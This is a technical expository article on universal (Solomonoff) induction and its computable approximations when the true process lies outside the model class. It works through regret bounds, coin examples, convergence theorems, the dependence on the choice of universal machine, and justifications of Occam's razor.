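# Universal induction and its computable approximations when the true process is outside the model class

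## Prediction by mixtures, and what it means for the model class to be wrong

Universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a mathematical theory of prediction. A learner sees a sequence one symbol at a time and has to state probabilities for the next symbol without knowing what produces the sequence. Solomonoff's method takes every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It predicts with the weighted average and moves weight towards the hypotheses that have predicted well so far. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present this method as a gold standard for inductive reasoning. They attach one condition, that the set of hypotheses "must contain the true environment".

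The model classes used in practice rarely contain the process that produced the data, and a class that lacks it is called *misspecified*. Laplace, for example, estimated the chance of tomorrow's sunrise by treating each day as an independent trial with the same unknown probability. Ryabko (2019), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, calls assumptions of this kind obviously wrong and notes that independence is still among the most common ones in use. A more recent example is Large Language Bayes, a method in which a language model writes the candidate statistical models. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect a true model among the candidates. Solomonoff's class is vastly larger, but it still leaves something out unless all the probabilities in the world are computable, and no computer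 can carry out the full average over it.

### Measures, log loss and mixtures

Suppose the symbols come from a finite alphabet, and at each step the predictor assigns a probability to each possible next symbol before seeing it. Multiplying these probabilities along a string gives the probability of that string, and each string's probability equals the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol extensions. An assignment with this property is a *measure*. The process that generates the data is also a measure, so a set of measures can serve either as a list of candidates for the true process or as a list of competing predictors. Much of what follows depends on which is meant.

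*Log loss* is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred, summed over time and measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 adds one bit of loss, 1/4 adds two, and zero adds infinitely many. Because the step probabilities multiply, a predictor ρ has a total log loss of −log ρ(x) on the string x. The *KL divergence* of ρ from a source μ is the expected extra log loss from predicting with ρ instead of μ when the data come from μ. It is never negative, so no predictor has a lower expected log loss than the true process. The divergence over n symbols is the sum of the expected divergences at each of the n steps.

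A *mixture predictor* ξ averages a list of measures ν with positive weights w(ν) that sum to 1:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x).

The mixture's forecast for the next symbol a after data x is ξ(xa)/ξ(x). This is the average of the members' forecasts, with each prior weight w(ν) replaced by the *posterior weight* w(ν)ν(x)/ξ(x), so the definition already includes Bayesian updating. A member's weight rises or falls depending on whether it gave the data more or less probability than the mixture did.

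*Regret* is the learner's cumulative loss minus that of a comparison predictor on the same data. For a mixture and one of its members, two lines bound it:

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) ν(x), since the other terms of the sum are at least zero;

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log ν(x) + log(1/w(ν)), taking negative logarithms of both sides.

The first line is the property of *dominance*. The second bounds the regret against ν by log(1/w(ν)) bits on every string of every length. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives this bound for single sequences. Ryabko derives it in expectation under an arbitrary source, and warns that the "trick" takes time to assimilate because the constant depends only on the prior weight, not on the source of the data. With a million equally weighted members, the mixture's loss stays within 20 bits of the best member's, however long the string. The argument requires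 ν to have positive weight, which is possible for every member of a finite or countable class but not for every member of an uncountable one, such as the coins of every possible bias.

### Three assumptions about the source

For any predictor of binary sequences, one can build a sequence by choosing at each step the symbol to which the predictor gave the lower probability. The predictor then loses at least one bit per symbol, no better than if it had always given both symbols probability 1/2, even though the sequence is deterministic. A theorem about prediction must therefore either restrict the source or give a weaker guarantee. Ryabko (2010), in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases*, distinguishes three ways to do this.

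In the *realizable* case, the true process μ belongs to the class. Regret against μ is then the extra loss relative to the truth, so the expected one-step divergences sum over all time to at most log(1/w(μ)). Since they are non-negative and their sum is bounded, they tend to zero, and the forecasts approach the true probabilities. Solomonoff's convergence theorem is this result for the class of all computable processes.

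In the *non-realizable* case, the data may come from any source. The members of the class serve as competitors, and the learner succeeds if its average loss is eventually no worse than that of the best member. If every member predicts badly, the learner can succeed while predicting just as badly.

Ryabko's *middle case* again allows the true process to lie outside the class, but assumes that some member predicts it with an average excess loss that tends to zero. The aim is a predictor whose average excess loss also tends to zero whenever such a member exists. For example, a coin whose probability of heads on toss t is 0.4 + 0.1/t starts fair and drifts towards 0.4. A class of coins with fixed biases does not contain this coin, but the 0.4 coin predicts it with an average excess loss that tends to zero.

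Ryabko illustrates the difference with Markov chains, processes in which the next symbol depends only on a limited number of preceding symbols. One person may believe that the data are Markovian, and another only that some Markov model will predict them well. A third knows nothing about the data and wants to exploit whatever Markovian regularity they contain. A solution to the third person's problem also solves the second's, and a solution to the second's also solves the first's.

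The reverse fails for stationary processes, those whose statistics do not change over time. B. Ryabko proved in 1988 that a single predictor can learn every one of them, in the sense that its average excess loss tends to zero. But no predictor solves the middle case for this class, because for any fixed sequence, some stationary process predicts it with average log loss tending to zero. Ryabko constructs such a process from a walk on the positive integers. From j the walk moves to j+1 with probability j²/(j+1)² and otherwise returns to 1, and at j it outputs the j-th symbol of the chosen sequence. The probability of starting at 1 and climbing n steps without a return is a constant divided by (n+1)², so the log loss on the chosen sequence grows only like 2 log n, which is negligible per symbol. A solution to the middle case would therefore have to predict every sequence, which is impossible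 because for any predictor we can construct a sequence that it predicts badly.

Information theorists describe the range of assumptions with two sets, one of hypotheses and a larger one of possible sources. Feder and Polyanskiy (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*, study the smallest regret that a learner can guarantee against every source in the larger set. This regret lies between its value when the source is in the hypothesis class and its value for an arbitrary individual sequence. In the same framework, a predictor's expected excess loss over the truth equals its expected regret against the best hypothesis plus the divergence of that hypothesis from the truth. Vituri and Feder (2026) build this identity into their definition of regret in *Misspecified Universal Learning*. The regret against the best hypothesis arises because the predictor has to learn,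 while the divergence arises because the class is wrong, so learning within the class cannot reduce it.

### Two wrong coins

In a small example, the class contains two coins with heads probabilities 0.4 and 0.7, each with prior weight 1/2. The real coin is fair.

Before the first toss, the mixture's forecast for heads is 0.55, halfway between 0.4 and 0.7. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.4 coin by 4/7 and each tail multiplies them by 2, so a head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds are (8/7)⁵⁰, or about 794 to 1, in favour of the 0.4 coin, even though it is not the coin being tossed. The forecast for heads on the next toss is 0.4004.

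On these tosses the fair coin has a log loss of exactly 100 bits. The 0.4 coin pays 1.322 bits for each head and 0.737 for each tail, 102.9 bits in all, and the 0.7 coin comes to 112.6. The mixture's loss is 103.9 bits. Its regret against the 0.4 coin is just under one bit, as the bound requires, since log(1/w) is 1 when w is 1/2. If the tosses go on with heads half the time, the figures develop like this:

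| Tosses | Fair coin (bits) | 0.4 coin (bits) | Mixture (bits) | Mixture's regret against the 0.4 coin | Mixture's excess over the fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 102.9 | 103.9 | just under 1 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,029.4 | 1,030.4 | just under 1 | 30.4 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,294.5 | 10,295.5 | just under 1 | 295.5 |

The regret is a one-off loss, and the learner incurs nearly all of it in the first hundred tosses. The rest of the excess loss is the divergence of the 0.4 coin from the fair one, which adds about 0.029 bits per toss indefinitely. Of the three assumptions, only the non-realizable one fits this case, because the true process is outside the class and neither member's predictions of it improve with more tosses.

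*Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) notes that in the long run Bayesian averaging puts all its weight on the nearest member, however close the others are. Here that is the 0.4 coin, since the 0.7 coin lies further from the fair coin, at about 0.126 bits a toss. Over a short run, the odds can still favour the 0.7 coin by chance. In 100 tosses, they do so if the fair coin gives 56 or more heads, which happens about 14 per cent of the time.

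The posterior weights don't show any of this, because they depend only on how the members compare with one another. Odds of 794 to 1 can arise whether the favored member fits the data well or poorly. Comparing the forecasts with the results would soon reveal the poor fit, since 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is more than six standard deviations from the 400 expected from the 0.4 coin. The updating rule doesn't include that comparison.

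### Four things a guarantee may promise

The coin example shows that several desirable properties are distinct, although they are easy to treat as one because they all hold when the true process is in the model class.

*True forecasts* are probabilities that approach those of the real process. The mixture never produces them here, because it assigns a probability of 0.4 where the correct one is 0.5.

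The mixture achieves *low regret*, with a total of less than one bit over any number of tosses, however the real coin behaves.

A *good chosen hypothesis* matters to someone who wants to know which model to believe or use in a new problem. The posterior picks the better of the two coins, but whether that choice is good depends on its purpose, and the confidence in it can be quite unwarranted. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, discuss a similar class with biases 0.2 and 0.8. If the real coin is fair, both members are equally far from the truth. Yet each head multiplies the odds for the 0.8 coin by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so 55 heads in 100 tosses give odds of about a million to one for that coin. In more than a third of such 100-toss runs, the odds favour one coin or the other at least this strongly. Even so,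 the mixture's regret against the better of the two never exceeds one bit.

*Good decisions* are actions whose loss is only slightly greater than that of someone who knows the truth. When the truth is inside the class, Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* bounds the loss from acting on the mixture in terms of the loss from acting on the truth. Rathmanner and Hutter give a version for losses between 0 and 1 per step, in which the square roots of the two expected total losses differ by at most √(2 ln(1/w(μ))). The average extra loss per step from not knowing the truth therefore tends to zero.

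The bound gives no guarantee for the fair coin, which has no weight in the mixture, and how much the learner loses by using the false forecast depends on the decision it faces. If it only has to guess heads or tails, the forecast leads it to guess tails every time, which is right half the time, and no other rule does better. But if someone offers, before each toss, a ticket that costs 55 cents and pays a dollar on tails, the learner buys every ticket once its forecast for tails has settled near 0.6. It expects to gain about 5 cents a toss, but loses 5 cents a toss on average for as long as the offer stands.

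There are four approaches to the problem of having no true hypothesis in the class. The first, Solomonoff's, is to make the class so large that the problem rarely arises. The second settles for low regret and tries to achieve it against stronger competitors. The third is to work out where the posterior ends up and how to change the updating when it ends up somewhere bad. The fourth is to stop requiring a hypothesis to describe the whole process.

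## The first answer: a class that contains every computable process

Solomonoff's class contains every computable measure, so only a process with uncomputable probabilities can lie outside it. A measure is *computable* if some program can take any string and return its probability to any given precision. Coins and Markov chains with rational probabilities are computable, as is any deterministic sequence a program can print, such as the digits of π. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, gives the general reason for choosing such a large class, which is that the larger the class, the weaker the assumption that it contains the true process.

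Rathmanner and Hutter also defend prediction as the task to study. Classification, regression and concept learning can all be framed as predicting the next item in a sequence, so a method that predicts every computable sequence well covers them too. They say Solomonoff arguably solved the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference.

### Why the class contains semimeasures

Programs are countable, so every computable measure can have a positive weight. Solomonoff's theory sets the weights by *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed universal machine (one that can run the programs of every other machine). A hypothesis ν gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)), so each additional bit of program length halves the weight. No program the machine accepts is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights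 at or below 1.

No program can list all the computable measures and nothing else, although that would be the natural class to average over. If a program could, the weighted average of the list would itself be computable. A second program could then apply the construction that defeats any predictor to this average, choosing at each step a symbol with a forecast of at most 0.6, so that the average's probability for the sequence tends to zero. But this sequence is computable, so the measure that predicts it with certainty is on the list, and by dominance the average's probability for the sequence can never fall below that measure's weight, which is a contradiction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the argument to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic.

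There is no way to tell in general which programs define a measure. A program may return sensible probabilities for a million strings and then run forever on the next one. Around 1970, Leonid Levin solved this problem by admitting such programs and treating the probability they never assign as lost. A *semimeasure* assigns each string a probability at least as large as the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol extensions, whereas a measure requires equality. A semimeasure is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce lower bounds that rise towards its values, even if there is no way to tell how close they are.

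Unlike the computable measures, these objects can all go on one list. Take any program that prints candidate lower bounds, and add a filter that blocks every increase that would break the inequality. If the program stalls, the bounds stop rising, and the result is still a semimeasure. No filter can guarantee a measure in the same way, because no finite stage of the calculation reveals whether the missing probability will arrive. Solomonoff's mixture M is the average over this list:

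M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x), summed over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν.

M is not computable, but it is lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class it averages over. Hutter shows that this advantage would be lost if the class also included every measure that a program can approximate without one-sided bounds, because no semimeasure of that kind dominates them all.

Solomonoff's construction feeds random coin flips to a universal machine and takes the probability that its output begins with x. A given ℓ-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so strings with short programs are likely. Probability is lost because some programs print x and then halt, or run forever without printing anything more. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) recall in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that the two constructions agree up to multiplicative constants. Rescaling M's forecasts at each step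 so that they add up to 1 gives a true measure that still dominates everything that M dominates, but this measure is no longer lower semicomputable.

### The convergence theorem

Suppose the data come from a computable measure μ. Solomonoff's 1978 theorem limits the total error of M's forecasts over all time. The proof has three steps and is simpler in natural logarithms, which introduce a factor of ln 2 when converting from bits.

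The first step is dominance. Since μ is one of the terms in the sum that defines M,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x), and therefore ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2 for every string x.

The second step is the chain rule, by which the KL divergence over n symbols is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. Let d_t be the divergence of M's forecast from the true probabilities at step t, given the symbols before it. Taking expectations in the first step then gives

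E[d₁] + E[d₂] + … + E[dₙ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on n, so the bound holds for the infinite sum.

The third step turns divergence into squared error. M's forecasts may add up to less than 1, so add an extra outcome, "no further symbol", with the missing probability. Its true probability is zero, which leaves d_t unchanged. Now let v be the total amount by which M's forecasts exceed the true probabilities, over the outcomes where they do. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the shortfalls on the other outcomes also total v. A sum of squares of non-negative numbers is at most the square of their sum, so the squared errors add up to at most v² + v². Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that 2v² ≤ d_t. The squared errors at step t are therefore at most d_t in total, and

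Σ_t E[ Σ_a (M(a|past) − μ(a|past))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

The errors are non-negative and their sum has a finite expectation, so with probability 1 the sum is finite and the errors tend to zero. The bound is for the mixture M defined above. Using Solomonoff's coin-flip version or a different universal machine adds a constant that does not depend on μ to the right-hand side.

If the shortest program for μ has 100 bits, the total expected squared error is at most 100 × 0.693, or about 69. Hutter states the bound for a single symbol of a binary alphabet, where it is half as large. The forecast for heads is therefore wrong by 0.1 or more on at most 3,466 steps in expectation. If μ is deterministic, the first step of the derivation is enough to show that M's log loss over the whole infinite sequence is at most K(μ) bits.

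Hutter warns against inferring a rate of convergence from the bound, because the errors need not shrink steadily. For example, if the squared error is 1/√t whenever t is a perfect cube and zero otherwise, the sum is finite, although the errors at those times far exceed 1/t. The bound also doesn't guarantee accurate early forecasts. The squared errors in one step can add up to 2, so the total of 69 for a 100-bit program would allow M to be as wrong as possible for the first 34 steps. A program of 100 bits is very short, about a dozen characters of text. For a one-kilobyte program, the total rises to about 5,700, which would allow the worst possible forecasts for more than 2,800 steps.

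### Stronger guarantees, and a limit

Predictions can converge one step ahead and still disagree about the distant future, because small errors can accumulate. For example, the one-step probabilities of a fair coin and a coin whose probability of heads on toss t is 1/2 + 1/(4√t) converge, yet some event about the infinite sequence has probability 1 for one coin and 0 for the other. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if every event with positive probability under the true process μ also has positive probability under the predictor, then, with μ-probability 1, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event tends to zero as the data accumulate. Statisticians call this *merging of opinions*. A dominating mixture meets this condition, so the result covers the rescaled M, and Sterkenburg uses it to prove the convergence of mixtures generally. The theorem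 gives no rate of convergence.

For decisions, Rathmanner and Hutter's bound on the square roots of the losses applies with w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)). With K(μ) = 100, the two square roots differ by at most 11.8. If a predictor that knew μ would make 100,000 errors on average in a million guesses, M would average at most about 107,600. If that predictor would make none, M would average at most 139 in total, however long the sequence.

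These are averages over possible runs, and a user may care more about the run that actually happens. Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026), in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds*, give bounds for a single run when the loss is bounded and the learner knows the number of rounds T in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average extra loss per round is below a constant times 1/√(Tδ). For a 100-bit process, a million rounds and losses between 0 and 1, their bound is 0.17 at 99 per cent confidence, while the bound on the expected value is about 0.006. They also prove that the dependence on δ cannot be improved in general, by constructing a predictor that usually has no extra loss but occasionally does almost as badly as possible.

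That construction does not limit M. The impossibility result concerns bounds that use only an expected distance between the predictor and the truth, while M meets the stronger condition of dominating μ on every string. Hutter and Muchnik (2007) use this dominance in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* to bound the total prediction error. They measure the error at each step by the Hellinger distance, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The chance that the total over all time exceeds K(μ) ln 2 by c or more is at most e^(−c/2). Inserting their result into an intermediate inequality of Frey and colleagues, and using the rescaled M, lowers the figure of 0.17 to about 0.024. The term that depends on the confidence level then grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

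All of these results allow exceptions with probability zero. The natural candidates are sequences that look wrong for μ, such as endless heads from a fair coin. Per Martin-Löf made this idea exact by defining a sequence as random for μ if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out. Levin showed that a sequence is random in this sense exactly when M never gives its first n symbols more than some fixed multiple of the probability that μ gives them. Since M can define randomness, it would be fitting if M converged on every random sequence.

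Hutter and Muchnik constructed a universal mixture M and a sequence, Martin-Löf random for the fair coin, on which M's forecasts fail to converge to 1/2. They left open whether another choice of M would avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf convergence of Solomonoff's mixture*, proved that no universal mixture converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences. Hutter and Muchnik did find a non-universal mixture that does.

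Hutter gives an example of how a mixture can get stuck in this way. The class has two coins with heads probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 and equal weights, and the data alternate tails, heads, tails, heads. After every pair the two weights are equal again, so the mixture's forecast for heads switches between 1/2 and 3/8 forever. Neither coin's weight ever far exceeds the other's, so a test that compares only these two cannot reject either. For M this has no practical effect if the data really come from μ, because such a sequence then has probability zero. But the attempt to replace "with probability 1" with a property of an individual sequence fails.

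### The choice of machine

The constant in the convergence theorem depends on the universal machine that defines K. Two universal machines can each run the other's programs after reading a translator, so their values of K differ by at most the length of the translator. That length can be arbitrarily large, but it does not depend on the process or the amount of data, and it does not affect whether M converges.

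Suppose a machine reads its first thousand input bits. If they are all ones, it passes the rest of its input to an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it copies the rest to its output. This machine is universal, because it can run any program that has a thousand ones placed in front of it. But when its input is random, it almost always copies random bits, so its mixture gives the fair coin a prior weight of 1 − 2^(−1000) and the ordinary M a weight of 2^(−1000). If the data are all ones, the mixture still gives another one a probability below 0.501 after 990 symbols. It starts to predict ones strongly soon after the thousandth symbol. The theorem holds throughout, because the 1,000-bit translator adds 693 to the bound on the total squared error.

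The theorem does not guarantee good forecasts within a billion steps until someone chooses the machine, because we can build the same trap with a billion ones instead of a thousand. The trap is more serious when the predictor also chooses actions. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) shows that an unlucky or adversarial prior can make AIXI, an agent that plans with a universal mixture, misbehave drastically. Leike concludes that measures of intelligence based on such a prior are entirely subjective.

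The obvious defence is that nobody would choose this machine, because its instruction set was built to be unhelpful. Translators between ordinary programming languages are short compared with large data sets. But "ordinary" has no formal definition. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest. It also makes a more modest proposal, which is to list properties that a reasonable machine ought to have and prove that some machine has all of them. Even after such a proof, one would still have to compare the constants of the machines that have these properties. Another reply to the example, based on information theory, is covered under the second answer.

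### Whether the prior justifies simplicity

Defenders of universal induction often claim that it vindicates Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) reconstructs their argument. The first premise is that Solomonoff's predictors favour simplicity, in the sense that they give more probability to data with shorter descriptions. The second premise, which is the convergence theorem, is that these predictors are reliable. The conclusion is that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

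Sterkenburg accepts the theorem but denies that the conclusion follows. He uses a representation theorem to rewrite Solomonoff's predictors as Bayesian mixtures over all *effective* sources, meaning those that a program can approximate from below. Any Bayesian mixture converges when the true source is in its class. So the argument shows reliability only under the assumption that the source is effective, and simplicity plays no part in it.

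The proof above uses the weight of μ only once, in the first step, and would work with any positive weight. If the weights of a 20-bit hypothesis and a 20,000-bit one were swapped, M would still converge to either one when it is true, although the bound on total squared error for the first would rise from about 14 to about 13,900. Weighting by program length determines which true hypotheses the learner finds quickly. It is a good choice if short programs on the chosen machine describe the world, but the theorem is not evidence that they do.

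Some bias towards simplicity is unavoidable. Only finitely many hypotheses can have a weight above, say, one in a million, so all hypotheses that need programs longer than some length must weigh less than that. But this holds for every prior and every universal machine, so it gives no reason to rank a particular 20-bit hypothesis above a particular 20,000-bit one.

There may be a better justification for the razor in Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), which concerns regularization, the practice of accepting a worse fit to the data in return for a simpler hypothesis. Statistical learning theory provides guarantees that a hypothesis's performance on the observed data reflects its performance on new data. To benefit from those guarantees, a learner has to trade some fit for simplicity. This justification does not assume that the truth is simple or depend on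 Solomonoff's prior.

### Whether the world is computable

If the theory really assumes effectiveness, the case for the first answer depends on whether nature satisfies that assumption. The Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person could calculate by following rules, does not settle this because it concerns algorithms. Solomonoff's method needs a *physical* version of the thesis, on which a program can simulate any natural process. In its favour, physicists routinely solve the equations of their theories numerically, to whatever precision their computing resources allow, and can calculate the probabilities of quantum mechanics in the same way. A defender can add that nobody has produced a device whose output demonstrably has no computable source.

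Observation alone could not show that a physical process is uncomputable. Some computable measure gives every finite record a positive probability, and every finite record is also the beginning of uncountably many uncomputable sequences. Sterkenburg calls the thesis that physical processes are computable hard to evaluate. The success of numerical physics shows that computable models closely approximate the processes physicists have studied, but not that the processes themselves are computable.

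Some processes outside the class can be approximated closely enough for M to predict them well. A coin whose bias is an uncomputable number is one example. Laplace's rule, which averages over all biases and forecasts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses, is a computable measure. On any sequence of n tosses, its log loss exceeds that of the best coin for that sequence by at most log(n + 1) bits, or about 20 bits for a million tosses. M dominates Laplace's rule, so it loses at most a constant more. M's average excess loss per toss therefore tends to zero, as Ryabko's middle case requires.

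For others it isn't. Gregory Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a universal machine halts on random input. Its binary digits are fixed, so a device that printed them would be deterministic, and a predictor that used the device's rule would have no loss. But the digits are Martin-Löf random with respect to the fair coin. By Levin's criterion, M's log loss on the first n digits is at least n bits minus a constant, so in the long run M does no better than always forecasting 1/2. We have no physical reason to expect such a device, but the defence is incomplete without a reason to exclude it.

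Computability alone would not be enough in practice either, because it sets no limit on K(μ). A full description of the process behind a learner's observations could take more bits than the learner will ever receive, in which case the bound exceeds any error the learner could make in its lifetime. The first answer guarantees eventual success in any computable world, but guarantees it within a useful time only if the world's program is short on an arbitrarily chosen machine.

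The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, does not share the computability limits of statisticians. Sterkenburg takes this as a reason to assume that the predictors are computable, rather than the source. Any method that people could use must be computable, whatever the world is like, so one can ask how M compares with those methods.

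## The second answer: compete with the best available predictor

On every sequence, M's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis ν in its class by at most K(ν) bits. This is the log(1/w) bound with w = 2^(−K(ν)), and it needs no assumption about where the sequence comes from. The hypotheses can therefore serve as predictors to compare M against, and none of them has to be true. They include every computable prediction method, from Laplace's rule to a trained neural network with all its weights. If a predictor's program takes up a megabyte, or 8 million bits, its total log loss can be at most 8 million bits lower than M's, however long the sequence is.

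### Sources outside the class

The same bound limits M's divergence from any source μ, computable or not. For every hypothesis ν and every string x,

log(μ(x)/M(x)) = log(μ(x)/ν(x)) + log(ν(x)/M(x)) ≤ log(μ(x)/ν(x)) + K(ν).

Write D_n(μ, ν) for the KL divergence of ν from μ over n symbols. Taking expectations over data from μ, and then choosing the ν that gives the smallest right-hand side, we get

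D_n(μ, M) ≤ min over ν of [ K(ν) + D_n(μ, ν) ].

K(ν) is fixed, while the approximation error D_n(μ, ν) can grow with the amount of data. If μ is in the class, setting ν = μ makes the error zero and leaves Solomonoff's bound. Otherwise, the ν that minimizes the sum may change with n, from a short, crude hypothesis when there is little data to a longer, more accurate one when there is more. M needs no rule for when to switch, because the inequality holds for every n.

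Take a coin whose probability of heads is an uncomputable number near 0.4. The comparison with Laplace's rule already limits M's excess loss to about log n bits, or 20 bits after a million tosses. The new inequality halves this. Let ν be a coin whose bias is the true one rounded to b binary digits. The rounding error is at most 2^(−b−1), and near 0.4 the divergence per toss is about three times the square of the error. For a million tosses, the two costs are as follows:

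| Digits of the bias in ν | Bits needed for the digits | Loss from rounding, at most (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | about 730 | about 735 |
| 8 | 8 | 11.5 | 19.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.04 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 20 | under 0.001 | 20.0 |

The sums exclude the fixed length of the coin program and the few bits that encode the number of digits. The best number of digits is about half of log n, because the total loss from rounding is then below one bit. M's excess is therefore about 10 bits after a million tosses, and it grows by one bit each time the number of tosses quadruples.

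Little of the 10 bits is due to the bias being uncomputable. Ryabko gives ½ log n + 1 bits as the best achievable total for a learner that has to discover a coin's bias from n tosses, so M does about as well as a method designed for coins.

### The sequence built against M

Any predictor loses at least one bit per symbol if the source always produces the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability. No approximation helps M against such a source. But by the regret bound, M loses at most K(ν) bits more than ν, so ν loses at least n − K(ν) bits on the first n symbols of the same sequence. No computable predictor therefore finds a regularity here that M misses. For example, a predictor with a 1,000-bit program loses at least 0.999 bits per symbol over the first million symbols.

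No test that a program can carry out can distinguish the sequence from fair coin tosses. M never assigns the sequence's first n symbols a probability above 2^(−n), so by Levin's criterion the sequence is Martin-Löf random for the fair coin. A predictor that always forecasts 1/2 loses exactly n bits on these symbols, and M loses at most a constant more. M loses at least one bit at every step, so its losses above one bit per step sum to at most that constant over all time, and its forecasts approach 1/2.

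The sequence does have an exact definition, and a predictor that could calculate M would have no loss on it. Programs can approximate M ever more closely, and Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider how long a predictor using such an approximation would have to run to beat M. If it stops after a fixed time, it is computable, so it can beat M by at most the length of its program plus the bits needed to state the time limit, up to a constant. A k-bit description can specify a time limit as long as the longest run of any k-bit program that eventually halts, and this time grows faster than any computable function of k. To beat M by k bits, the predictor must run for about that long. Among Turing machines with five internal states, the longest run that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. One six-state machine halts after a number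 of steps too large for anyone to write out in decimal notation.

### What a rival has to know

K(ν) is often a poor estimate of how much a rival can gain. Suppose the rival's program contains a million random bits, used as the starting weights of a neural network. K(ν) includes all of them, so the bound allows a gain of a million bits, even though random numbers unrelated to the data don't help predict it. Ebtekar and colleagues replace K(ν) with the information the rival's program contains about the data.

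They give the learner a background string q, which contains everything it can look up, such as a snapshot of the web and of its own disks. The universal machine can read q while it runs a program. M_q is the Solomonoff mixture for this machine. Now let p be the rival's complete code, and L the log loss. The information that p holds about x beyond q is the number of bits by which the learner's loss would fall if it could read p as well:

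I(p : x | q) = L(M_q, x) − L(M_pq, x).

A learner that can read p can also run it, so its loss is at most a constant c above the rival's. Substituting this into the definition gives the theorem for every string x:

L(M_q, x) − L(rival, x) ≤ I(p : x | q) + c.

The constant depends only on the universal machine. The full statement also subtracts any information q gives about the data beyond what p gives, so the possible advantage of a rival with less background information is even smaller.

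For example, if the data are 1,000 fair coin tosses and the rival's code contains the results of 300 of them, the rival loses 700 bits and M_q loses about 1,000. The 300-bit difference is the information about the tosses that someone put into the rival's code. If the code instead contains a million unrelated random bits, its information about the tosses is close to zero, and so is the rival's possible gain over M_q.

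A second theorem limits how anyone could obtain a better rival. Suppose a program of r bits writes the rival's code, with access to q and an unlimited supply of random numbers. The expected information in that code about the data is at most r bits plus a constant, and the chance of exceeding this limit by another 10 bits is at most 1 in 1,024. An engineer who starts from the learner's background can therefore improve on M_q by no more than the length of the new code she adds.

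Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that when the source is computable, its complexity given q bounds the regret against every rival, computable or not. This result adds background information to the first answer, and they regard it as the weaker justification. A learner's background restricts the predictors that people with the same background can build, but it does not restrict the world.

### How far this settles the choice of machine

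The first answer gives no way to decide which descriptions count as short, because that depends on the universal machine. Ebtekar and colleagues follow the philosopher Gerhard Schurz in asking which methods are *accessible*, meaning available to someone with the learner's information. They illustrate this with an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 that returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The rule f(x) = x fits these examples and predicts 0 for the input 0. The rule that takes the remainder of x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) after division by 19 fits them equally well and predicts 9. The second rule is shorter in some language, but a predictor could single it out before seeing the examples only if its code contained equivalent information.

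Background information also removes much of the machine's influence. The text of *Hamlet* has a long description on a bare machine, but a learner with a copy in its library needs only the address, which is very short. Similarly, if q contains an interpreter for a programming language, any program in that language can be described by its own text plus the interpreter's address. The amount of background information matters less than how easily a short program can find things in it. A library of every possible book is useless because the directions to a book are as complex as its text.

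This answers the worry that a learner might have chosen the wrong ordinary language well, because the learner can keep them all in q. It is a weaker answer to the objection about a machine that runs ordinary programs only after a thousand 1s. If that machine reads q, a program still needs the thousand 1s before it can look anything up. The theorem remains true, but its constant grows by about 1,000 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues rely on a choice of machine that keeps the constants small, and suggest one that everybody could accept as an obvious common standard. They also acknowledge that, for a finite background, M_q is just Solomonoff's original mixture on another machine. The theorem therefore gives a reason to prefer machines on which the learner's existing knowledge is easy to use, but someone still has to choose the machine that reads q.

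We must also choose what to put in the background q and what to treat as data. Suppose a learner has seen a long run of zeros. If the run is data, M's probability for a one next tends to zero as the run gets longer, because the rivals compete on the whole sequence and no rival with a short program switches to ones at just the right moment. If the run is background, the probability stays above a fixed positive number however long the run is, because the rivals compete only on what follows, and a rival that starts with a one needs only a short program. For a learner that faces many separate tasks, moving earlier tasks into the background gives a regret bound for each task but multiplies the bound on total regret by the number of tasks.

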